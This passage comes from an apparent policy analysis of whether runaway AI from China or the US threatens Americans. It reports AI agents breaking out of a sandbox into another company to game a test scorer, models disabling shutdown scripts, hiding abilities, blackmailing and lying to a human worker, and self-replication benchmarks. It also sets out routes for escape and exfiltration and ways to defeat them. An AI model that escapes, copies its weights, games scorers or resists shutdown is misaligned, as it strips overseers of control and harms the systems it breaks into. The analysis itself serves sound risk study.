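| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 7 |
| 27 billion parameters, 1 byte each | 27 GB | 3.6 minutes | 36 minutes | 1 |

Thirteen chips is a bare minimum, because their combined 1,040 gigabytes leaves very little room for the model's working memory. AI servers usually have eight chips each, so in practice the system would need two servers. It would also need fast links between the chips to run well, because the model uses many of them for every word it writes. These requirements rule out most of the computers a criminal can easily hijack. A million infected laptops would suit an ordinary computer worm but would run a frontier model poorly.

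How long it takes to send a model's weights abroad depends on how much outgoing traffic the developer allows. A good commercial connection could carry a one-terabyte file of model weights overnight. If the developer capped unexplained outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the transfer would take about three months. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. Such a cap works however clever the model is, unless the model gains control of the cap. That exception is serious because OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster in July.

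### What the self-replication tests found

Researchers have tested models on these steps since well before the July attack. AISI's RepliBench, from April 2025, divided the problem into getting the weights, hardware and money, and staying in place afterwards. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten tries at each task, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest form. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies, and AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

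Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a more alarming conclusion around the same time. They gave 32 models a simple set of tools and asked each to replicate itself, and 11 started a separate working copy. The main criticism is that the task left out nearly everything difficult. The agent already had access to the weights, the copy ran on the same machine, and the agent was following an instruction. A person could do the same with a few typed commands. The result does show that even some fairly small models have the skill to copy themselves, so protection has to come from restricting access to the weights and from the scarcity of hardware.

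Later tests added some of the missing parts. *SOCK* (September 2025), a benchmark, tested eight models on a range of replication tasks and found success in 65% of model-task pairings. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole chain across separate machines. Its agents had to break into a computer, transfer a model to it and start a copy that could attack the next one. Success rates ranged from 6% to 81%, depending on the model.

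Live in the Future reported that in one run, a model with 27 billion parameters copied itself through machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. But Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that Palisade had made the machines vulnerable on purpose. The outside experts it quotes were more worried about criminals who use agents to automate known attacks than about an uncontrolled AI acting on its own.

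The model that copied itself between countries is about 37 times smaller than the trillion-parameter example and fits on a single chip. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them copy an open-weight model from the Chinese Qwen family. The 81% came from a Claude model copying Qwen. In tests, small models have copied themselves and large models have broken into well-protected networks, but no public test has shown a frontier model both breaking into such a network and copying its own weights. A large system could still send out weaker models, as Claude did in the Palisade test. These could do damage themselves, but they would be less able to outwit anyone trying to stop them.

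A copy that gets out also has to earn enough money to keep running. In 2024, METR analyzed what it called rogue replication, in which agents outside anyone's control earn money, buy or rent hardware and multiply. It found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. It calculated, for example, that agents that captured 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That share is a generous assumption, because the agents would have to hide while competing with human criminals who also use AI, against banks that use it too. RepliBench's finding on identity checks pointed to a real obstacle in 2025, but such checks can't be relied on to stop models that can do original security research.

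### Where the chips are

The world has plenty of suitable hardware. Stanford University's AI institute estimates that global AI compute is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s (Stanford HAI, 2026). The H100 is an Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the estimate converts other chips to H100s by their computing power. Thirteen H100s are less than a millionth of that total. The difficulty for a runaway system is getting access to someone else's chips, or paying for them, without raising an alarm.

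Most of this hardware is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses customs and production records to trace the chips. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The gap is widening, and a Taiwanese news report on the same data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. According to the same report, China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

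An uncontrolled AI system looking for hardware may well look in the United States, wherever the system was built. If it chose chips at random, weighted by computing power, it would choose one in the United States about seven times out of ten. A system that escaped control in Hangzhou could end up running in a data centre in Virginia.

An uncontrolled system would have reason to prefer poorly secured computers, such as those of a small cloud firm with lax identity checks or a university cluster that nobody monitors at weekends. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and these companies can afford good security. Epoch AI also points out that a large part of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading AI labs, so much of it belongs to or serves organisations that may never have thought about a runaway model.

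An uncontrolled system could also have reasons to run in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An owner who is hiding chips from American investigators has a reason not to report a break-in. China also has a tenth of the world's compute, enough to run over a hundred thousand copies of the trillion-parameter model, so a Chinese system would not have to go abroad for lack of compute alone. The figures make America the most likely destination for a system that spreads widely, but not every system would necessarily go there.

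### Spreading through published weights

An open-weight model can cross borders without escaping, because its developer has already made it available to download in every country with internet access. Publication removes the hardest step in the copying route. The downloaded model still does nothing until someone with the necessary hardware runs it, and that person normally remains in control and can switch it off.

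Publishing a model's weights spreads the opportunity to lose control more than it spreads an uncontrolled system. In the formula for the chance that at least one developer loses control, *n* stood for a handful of companies. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, *n* includes everyone who runs it, and some of them will leave it unsupervised with a bank account and an internet connection. If one operator in a thousand is that careless, ten thousand operators will include about ten who are. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards.

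How much this matters depends on what the published models can do. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell clearly short of the best closed models in government tests. Booz Allen's testers think the rest of the world's models are closing the gap quickly. If someone publishes a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone with two servers will be able to run it under the conditions of the Zero Energy test, with safeguards off and no developer watching.

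### Working through people, and the biological route

A computer cannot do some things by itself, such as passing an identity check in person, plugging in a server or carrying a parcel. An uncontrolled system could pay someone to do them or trick someone into it. It would need money or a plausible story, and a way to keep in touch. In a test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the group that later became METR had the model ask a freelance worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half-jokingly, whether it was a robot, and the model claimed to have poor eyesight. The researchers handled parts of the exchange, so the test did not show that the model could have done this alone.

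Models have become much better at this kind of deception since. GAO describes how AI now helps criminals produce convincing phishing messages and deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people. When all the work happens online, hiring someone abroad is no harder than hiring someone nearby. The obstacles are payment checks, suspicious people and the trail that every accomplice leaves. An accomplice can also change sides and go to the police. This route is most plausible as support for the other routes, for instance when a system needs an account in a real person's name to rent hardware.

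Of the ways an uncontrolled system could cause harm across borders, a biological release would take the most preparation but the least effort to cross the border itself. Travellers could spread a contagious pathogen around the world while the system stayed in one data centre. But the system would first need biological knowledge that works in practice, materials, a laboratory, and skilled people who either helped willingly or didn't understand what they were making. Obtaining each of these would give someone a chance to notice. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that companies that make DNA to order can already use screening to detect and refuse requests for known pathogens.

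Almost all the evidence on AI and biological weapons concerns people who ask a model for help, as in the questions Anthropic put to DeepSeek's R1. None of the known losses or near-losses of control involved biology, and agents trying to fool a test scorer have no reason to spread a disease. The biological route belongs in the argument because the result could be so bad, but it is less well supported than the hacking route, where agents have already broken into another company.

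### Setting off a conflict between states

An uncontrolled system could also do its worst damage through a government's reaction to it. Suppose AI agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American electricity company's computers to look for something as trivial as a test answer. American officials would see an intrusion from Chinese servers into critical infrastructure, and at a tense time they might mistake it for preparation for war. This could happen even if the system had no plan and no hostility to the United States.

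The July attack gives an idea of how long the confusion might last. Ten days passed before OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source, even though the two companies had no quarrel and OpenAI was willing to admit responsibility. A Chinese developer would need its government's permission to make such an admission, and the US government would have to believe it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rival states can already sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects, and that fear of sabotage can deter any of them from seeking dominance. They also write that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurry "jeopardizes the security of all states". But if governments expect sabotage, they may see it where there is none. In early July, OpenAI's own agents knocked out part of its infrastructure. If a similar outage hit a national project worried about foreign attack, officials might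 first suspect a rival power.

Human caution is the main thing that would keep such an accident from starting a war. Governments discover foreign hackers in their networks all the time and rarely respond with force. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, which at least keeps a malfunctioning system from making that decision itself. A war would require a series of bad judgements by people who have time to think. Any single accident is unlikely to lead to one, but better computer security in America would not rule it out, because the officials who misread the event could be in Beijing.

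### What would stay inside one data centre

Many serious accidents would not spread beyond the building where they started. An agent could ruin a training run, delete its developer's records or seize a cluster that has no outside connection, and the developer would suffer nearly all the harm. ROME did reach an outside computer, but the known harm was that Alibaba temporarily lost the use of some of its own chips. A tight cap on outgoing data also keeps a very large model from getting out for the time being.

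A loss of control can spread across borders if the system has a working network connection and the skill to use it, if others obtain its weights, or if it sets off something that spreads without it, such as a disease or a military alert. While the system runs only where it started, the developer can stop it by shutting down the chips, as OpenAI did in July, though this doesn't recover stolen passwords or repair damaged machines. Once copies are running in several countries, no single company or government can shut them all down.

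Cotra's scenario of a hidden presence inside an AI company looks harmless at first. A system that quietly influenced the training of its successors might have no visible effect outside the data centre for months. When the company released the next model, that influence would reach customers in many countries at once.

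## Does it matter which country the system comes from?

The origin premise, that a system's country of origin does not protect Americans from the harm, is easy to overstate. It could be true even if American systems were three times as dangerous to Americans as Chinese ones, or the reverse, as long as neither danger was close to zero. Only the strong version of the argument requires the two dangers to be equal.

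### Whom an uncontrolled system would harm

An AI system's country of origin matters a great deal when a government is directing it at an enemy, but not when the system is out of control. An uncontrolled system no longer follows its operators, so it doesn't serve their government either. It will harm whoever stands between it and its goal or owns something it can use, regardless of whether its developer is loyal or hostile to the United States.

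The July 2026 attack fits this account. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another American company, to look for clues about a test scorer. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face then analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. ROME took computing power from its makers at Alibaba. Two cases prove little, but in both the system harmed people in its builder's own country.

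Chinese officials worry about American models in much the same way. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger his country's critical information infrastructure. He may have been thinking more of American hackers than of runaway software, but an uncontrolled American system would endanger both countries.

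A serious objection is that a system keeps its training when it stops obeying its operators. At the June 2025 hearing, Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, and that those from authoritarian countries will be "inescapably intertwined" with authoritarianism. Some evidence supports him. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, testified in April 2026 before a commission that advises Congress on China. His written testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when users said they were working for Tibetans or Uyghurs. A model with a similar bias against Americans might keep it after escaping.

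Lohn mentions no such bias, though, and the July attack suggests that trained-in values predict behaviour poorly, since the same training produced some agents that joined in and others that refused. He also notes that someone can plant a hidden trigger in a model with as few as 250 documents. A developer who used such a trigger would still control the system, so the result would be misuse, and the system's country of origin does predict the victims of misuse.

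### Models with mixed origins

It is also becoming harder to say where a model comes from. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found that Chinese organisations use increasingly sophisticated methods to train their models on the output of American ones (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

American companies build products on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP spent seven months investigating this practice, with evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. In their joint report, they found that Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without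 disclosing where it came from.

An agent that runs out of control in Ohio might use a model that a Beijing company trained partly on text generated in San Francisco. For stopping the agent, the computer's location matters more than the model's origins, because American police can get to a server in Ohio. The model's origins matter more for prevention, because if a fault comes from the original training, the companies that built on the model may all share it, perhaps without knowing.

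### How far behind China is

The most capable systems can do the most damage if control fails, and American companies have them. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and Britain's AISI have both since measured the gap between American models and others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches that model to American ones with similar abilities, and the lag is the time between their release dates. CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months*. The last estimate below is Zvi Mowshowitz's personal one, from *On Kimi K3*.

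| Estimate by | What it covers | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking, June 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, overall, July 2026 | at least 4 months, probably 6 |

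The gap in hacking ability has shrunk. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The House committees now reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind, at least in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's September 2026 report that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The committees say Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

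Some think the gap between American and Chinese AI has nearly closed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote after Kimi K3 came out that China "has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent. Others expect the gap to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests a lag of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on training with American models' output.

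Models that score within a few percentage points of each other on a benchmark can differ greatly in dangerous abilities. In July, NIST reported on a test of whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its general ability.

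The best estimate of the current gap is about six months, though anything from four to nine is defensible. This estimate covers only models outsiders can test, and American companies hold stronger ones in reserve, so the real gap is probably larger. The gap also means more than it used to. Mowshowitz writes that the lag is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". For example, in April 2026 no model had got through more than AISI's small, weakly defended network, and by December two had beaten Zero Energy.

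For now, the most likely source of the worst accident is an American company. But six months is little time to pass laws or negotiate treaties. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, was already a public product that month. If the lag is four to nine months, Chinese developers will have an equally capable model between about November 2026 and April 2027. They may take longer to match the research model that did most of the damage.

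### Eric Xu's remark and the two races

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, has suggested that Chinese developers haven't yet reached the dangerous level. He said in September 2026 that American developers may perceive a type of risk "that people in China or AI model providers in China cannot". He concluded that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can feel the risks too, while balancing development against safety (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, 2026). Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, also said that people at American companies "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster, but she didn't conclude that Chinese developers may need to speed up (Stan, *‘Speed up their pace’*, 2026).

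Xu is probably right about the difference, and it supports the idea that American systems are now the greater accident risk. His conclusion is much less convincing. If Chinese systems are safer because they are less capable, speeding up would remove that advantage. Developers can learn from accidents at other companies, since OpenAI published a great deal about the July attack. Huawei is also China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment and would benefit from faster development.

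Lohn testified that American and Chinese companies have different aims. He said American companies race to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, hoping to replace large parts of the workforce and have AI improve itself. Chinese companies, he said, compete for wide use by offering free models that are good enough for many jobs and cheaper to develop. If he is right, the risk from American AI is concentrated in a few companies with extremely capable models, while the risk from Chinese AI is spread over a very large number of users with somewhat weaker ones.

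That describes where most of the effort goes, but the two races overlap. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is hard to explain if Moonshot only wanted a cheap, adequate model. At one byte per parameter, it needs at least 35 of the 80-gigabyte chips described earlier. Xu's advice to speed up is also advice to enter the American race. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Chinese companies are putting significantly more resources into agents, which can do harm without a person carrying it out.

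### Can America manage this at home?

Clark made the best-known claim that origin matters. He told the June 2025 hearing that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China". According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript, he had just described the test in which Claude tried blackmail and said that models from every major AI lab behave similarly when tested. His claim was therefore about who can deal with the problem, not about whether American models behave better.

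The second half is literally true, since American inspectors can't walk into a data centre in Hangzhou and no American judge can order its owner to switch it off. The United States can still influence what happens there. Clark himself recommended export controls on chips, and American companies can publish safety methods for Chinese developers to copy. The Chinese government can also act. It has fewer legal restraints than Washington, so it could probably shut down a domestic company's machines faster if it knew about the danger and wanted to.

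The first half is more doubtful. American investigators can get a warrant to search a company, and a court can order it to stop doing something. But Lohn found few bills, and even fewer laws, that force AI developers to secure their systems. He named two state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, and described their demands for incident reports as generic and their demands for cyber defences as abstract. Clark seems to have known that the means were incomplete, because moments later he asked Congress to fund more federal testing of AI models at CAISI.

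The July attack tested the claim thirteen months after he spoke. OpenAI would presumably have obeyed an order to stop its agents, so a lack of legal authority was not the problem. It stopped them itself once it understood what they were doing, but it did not notice anything was wrong until 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended. The FBI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face, not from OpenAI. Anthropic, Clark's own company, later disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during tests.

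Clark's comparison therefore holds, because the United States has more ways to deal with an accident in California than with one in China. But this does not show that it will deal with either one in time.

### Published weights

Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models far more often than their American rivals do, and Lohn testified that American companies have lost the lead among open models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. A dangerous Chinese model is therefore more likely than an American one to end up with thousands of operators, any of whom could lose control of their copy.

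The House committees add that anyone can remove a published model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Their main example of harm is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. That is misuse, and most of their report deals with misuse or with America's commercial dependence on China. But missing safeguards would also leave a careless operator with less protection.

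Chinese developers have shown some concern about this. In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to fix a few known problems, but Z.ai cannot recall copies of the weights if a new problem turns up after the release.

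Publication also helps outsiders find out what a model can do. In Huawei's record of his remarks, Xu says that most Chinese models are open and their progress is fairly transparent, while perhaps only the American companies know how advanced theirs are. CAISI and AISI can download an open Chinese model and test it without asking anyone. They need an American company's cooperation to test its unreleased models, which are the ones its employees worry about most.

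### Late warnings

A company that is open about its models may still be slow to disclose accidents. OpenAI took ten days to identify itself in July, and Alibaba's researchers disclosed ROME's mining in a technical report, which is a slow way to warn others. A company in either country may fear lawsuits or embarrassment, and a Chinese company also has to consider what its government will allow.

Reuters noted that OpenAI promised in September 2026 to disclose unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour regularly, and the two governments agreed that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke doubts that the channel will be dependable in a crisis, because Beijing declined a Pentagon call on an existing crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon affair. A government can also report only what it knows, so if a Chinese developer were as slow to notice an incident as OpenAI was, Beijing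 would have nothing to report.

### Chinese rules and Chinese practice

Clark told the 2025 hearing that DeepSeek tested its models for conformity with Communist Party doctrine and did no other safety work. Whether or not that is true, Chinese officials have written about loss of control for longer than many Americans realise. The main documents come from TC260, a national standards committee under the internet regulator.

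TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* in September 2024. According to The Straits Times, the committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called this change a "major leap" in how China governs AI (China Daily, 2025). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the document as evidence of growing concern among China's technical experts and policy advisers.

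TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) goes further, warning that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape human control. It lists models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into real outside systems to improve a test score. It does not name OpenAI, but the last example closely resembles the July attack. It also admits that developers of open models cannot repair every copy, and criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them.

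Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the framework, which is not law, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) as guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick. The framework makes promoting innovation the first priority. More specific guidelines from May 2026 call on developers of agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Reuters reported in September that China was also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

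It is much harder to establish how far developers follow all this. CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security mixed. NIST found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack its targets. These results are some evidence of how easily a criminal could use the models, but little evidence of whether Moonshot or Z.ai watches its own agents. They also can't be used to rank the two countries, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

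Independent groups fill part of the gap. In 2025 Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks, including loss of control. Thorbecke cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". So some Chinese developers have considered the problem. But OpenAI also had policies and alarms, and its staff let the test continue, so a framework and a warning do not show how a company would respond when an alarm goes off.

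Chinese government documents address loss of control more directly than American federal law does, but nobody outside the companies has the evidence to say which country's developers are more careful in practice.

### An example with invented numbers

The differences can be combined in a short formula:

harm = chance of loss × chance of reaching Americans × chance that defence fails

"Harm" here means the chance that Americans suffer a serious accident over a given period, and "loss" means losing control of a system that could cause one. The figures below are invented.

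| Origin of the system | Loss | Reaches Americans | Defence fails | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 2% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.72% |
| Chinese | 1% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49% |

Loss of control is more likely in the United States than in China because American companies run the most capable models. An American system is also more likely to reach Americans, since it already runs on American networks. But defence against it is less likely to fail, because US authorities can get to the developer and its machines. A Chinese system is less likely to reach Americans, but by the time it does, US authorities may be unable to reach anyone who can switch off the original.

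With these figures, the danger from American systems is about one and a half times the danger from Chinese ones. Even if American companies were perfectly safe, a danger of 0.49% would remain, or two-fifths of the total. Both dangers matter, but they are not equal, so the example supports the weak version of the argument and contradicts the strong version's claim that origin makes no difference.

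Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the inputs because, for a superintelligence, they would put all three factors close to 1 whoever built it. The difference between countries would then disappear. Their reasoning does not cover the kind of agent that attacked Hugging Face.

For such agents, a small change in the assumptions could reverse the ranking. If the chance of losing control of a Chinese system rose from 1% to 1.5%, perhaps because the capability gap closed, the Chinese figure would be 0.74%, higher than the American one. If American defences worked as well against foreign systems as against domestic ones, the Chinese figure would fall to 0.28%.

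## Could the United States defend itself?

The defence premise is that the United States could not dependably stop the harm once it arrived. American policy can affect this premise more directly than the others, because hospitals and power companies can improve their security whatever happens in China.

To stop an uncontrolled system, somebody has to notice it, work out what it is, cut off its computers and accounts, repair whatever it exploited, and keep essential services running in the meantime. Private companies own most of the machines involved, so they would have to do most of this work. Federal agencies can investigate and advise almost anywhere but can give orders in far fewer places.

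### Noticing the activity

In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. No federal agency was positioned to detect it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) monitors the networks of civilian federal agencies, and the National Security Agency (NSA) helps protect military and classified ones, but neither routinely watches the traffic of private companies.

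The federal government therefore depends on companies to report incidents. A 2022 law directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious intrusions within 72 hours, but operators can only report intrusions they notice. A developer whose agents had escaped could give an earlier and more useful warning. But according to *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026), none of the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York would have required a report of the July incident.

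The agents at least used the kinds of techniques that security teams look for every day. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how the agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software, then used stolen credentials to move between servers.

Hidden channels are harder to spot, because a company that believes its sandbox is sealed has little reason to watch for leaks. The same article describes how Check Point, a security company, tested the sandbox in which ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked web traffic but let programs look up internet addresses, and those lookups could carry commands in and data out. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026.

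Even a watchful company would have little time to respond, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over the Zero Energy test network. The July agents also moved quickly, taking thousands of actions over a weekend. A system that took only ten actions a day with a real employee's password would be much harder to notice.

### Working out who is responsible

Hugging Face could tell within days that its intruder was an AI agent, but not whether anyone had sent it. Many of the experts Bailey spoke to assumed that a foreign government was probing American defences. The mistake was reasonable, because an agent's commands look much the same whether or not a person is directing it.

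A 2016 presidential directive made the FBI responsible for investigating major cyber incidents, while the Office of the Director of National Intelligence combines intelligence from the spy agencies. To identify an attacker, investigators usually look at its servers, tools and apparent purpose. An uncontrolled AI system might run on hacked computers in a third country and use methods copied from published accounts of Chinese hacking. The developer's logs could settle who or what was behind the attack, but only if the developer had noticed a problem and was free to share them.

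RAND, a non-profit research organisation, designed an exercise on this problem and ran it four times, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-hour sessions, in which players acted as the president's most senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

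The "Robot Insurgency" scenario opened with a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles and targeted self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories for unknown reasons.

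While the attacker was unknown, players in every session tried to work out who was most likely responsible, and above all whether China was involved. They said a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for moves to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players would want China in a coalition against them. If an uncontrolled AI was responsible, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

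The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Blaming the wrong country could turn an accident into a conflict. Suppose the United States blames China and moves forces towards Taiwan. Chinese officials, whose own networks are also under attack, might conclude that the United States had planned both the cyberattack and the mobilisation. Denials would not help much, because a guilty government would deny it too. The two countries best placed to stop the agents would be preparing to fight each other while the agents kept spreading.

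Uncertainty can also make leaders hesitate. The RAND players became more aggressive when they feared further attacks, but players in separate cyber war games described in The Republic of Agora (2025) responded more slowly and tentatively when they were unsure whether a government was responsible. One participant wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". Hesitation makes a war less likely, but it also gives an uncontrolled system more time to spread.

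The RAND exercise cannot show how likely such a crisis is, because its designers chose the scenario. They also gave the players the right answer after a week, but real investigators might wait much longer for it.

### Cutting off its computers and accounts

If the system is still in its developer's data centre, the developer can switch it off. If it is on rented cloud machines, the provider can suspend the account under its own terms of service, without a court order. If it is on hijacked computers in the United States, the FBI can act with a warrant. In April 2021, for example, a court let the FBI remove hackers' back doors from hundreds of American email servers without asking the owners first. For computers abroad, the US government needs a foreign government's help, or the military's Cyber Command would have to break into them, which could look like an attack.

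The legal basis for a much wider shutdown is doubtful. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. It is unclear whether runaway software would count as a threat of war, or whether a data centre would count as a wire communication facility. The RAND players also thought the government's practical ability to shut down robots, vehicles and industrial machinery was poor, and they had no good list of what to unplug first.

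Informal cooperation would probably be faster. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Days earlier, Trump and six AI companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. A call from Clayton might well persuade an American cloud company to suspend an account within the hour, but would be less likely to work if the account also hosted a hospital's records and the evidence was weak.

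None of these measures would be enough if copies were already running around the world. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who also worked on the exercise, studied that case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumed the system threatened a catastrophe and asked what the United States could do quickly, worldwide and on its own.

- It could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 of them. Buildings weaken the pulse, so it might wreck the power grid and spare the chips inside data centres. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike.
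- It could try to shut down the internet. The easiest target is probably the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the addresses would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Seizing control of the main traffic routes would require power over many foreign companies, and cutting cables would slow traffic without stopping it. Any successful shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services and the people trying to fight the system.
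- It could release other AI software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would multiply and use up the computing power the system needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find copies and delete them. The vermin might be hard to remove afterwards, and a hunter with enough freedom to win might escape control too.

Vermeer thinks the AI tools are the most promising of the three, though still highly speculative. He concludes that prevention is essential because existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, and that countries should plan a joint response before a crisis.

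His verdict applies to a narrow case because he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better when defenders know where the system is. The study is good evidence that the United States could not undo a worldwide spread by itself, but it provides little evidence about a system running in five known places. Defenders also can't count on finding an off switch by luck, like the one that halted the WannaCry worm in 2017.

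### Repairing what it exploited

Shutting down an AI system doesn't invalidate the passwords it stole or fix the software flaws it exploited. Software makers have to write the fixes, and computer owners have to install them. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install a fix by a deadline, but it can only urge a private hospital to do the same.

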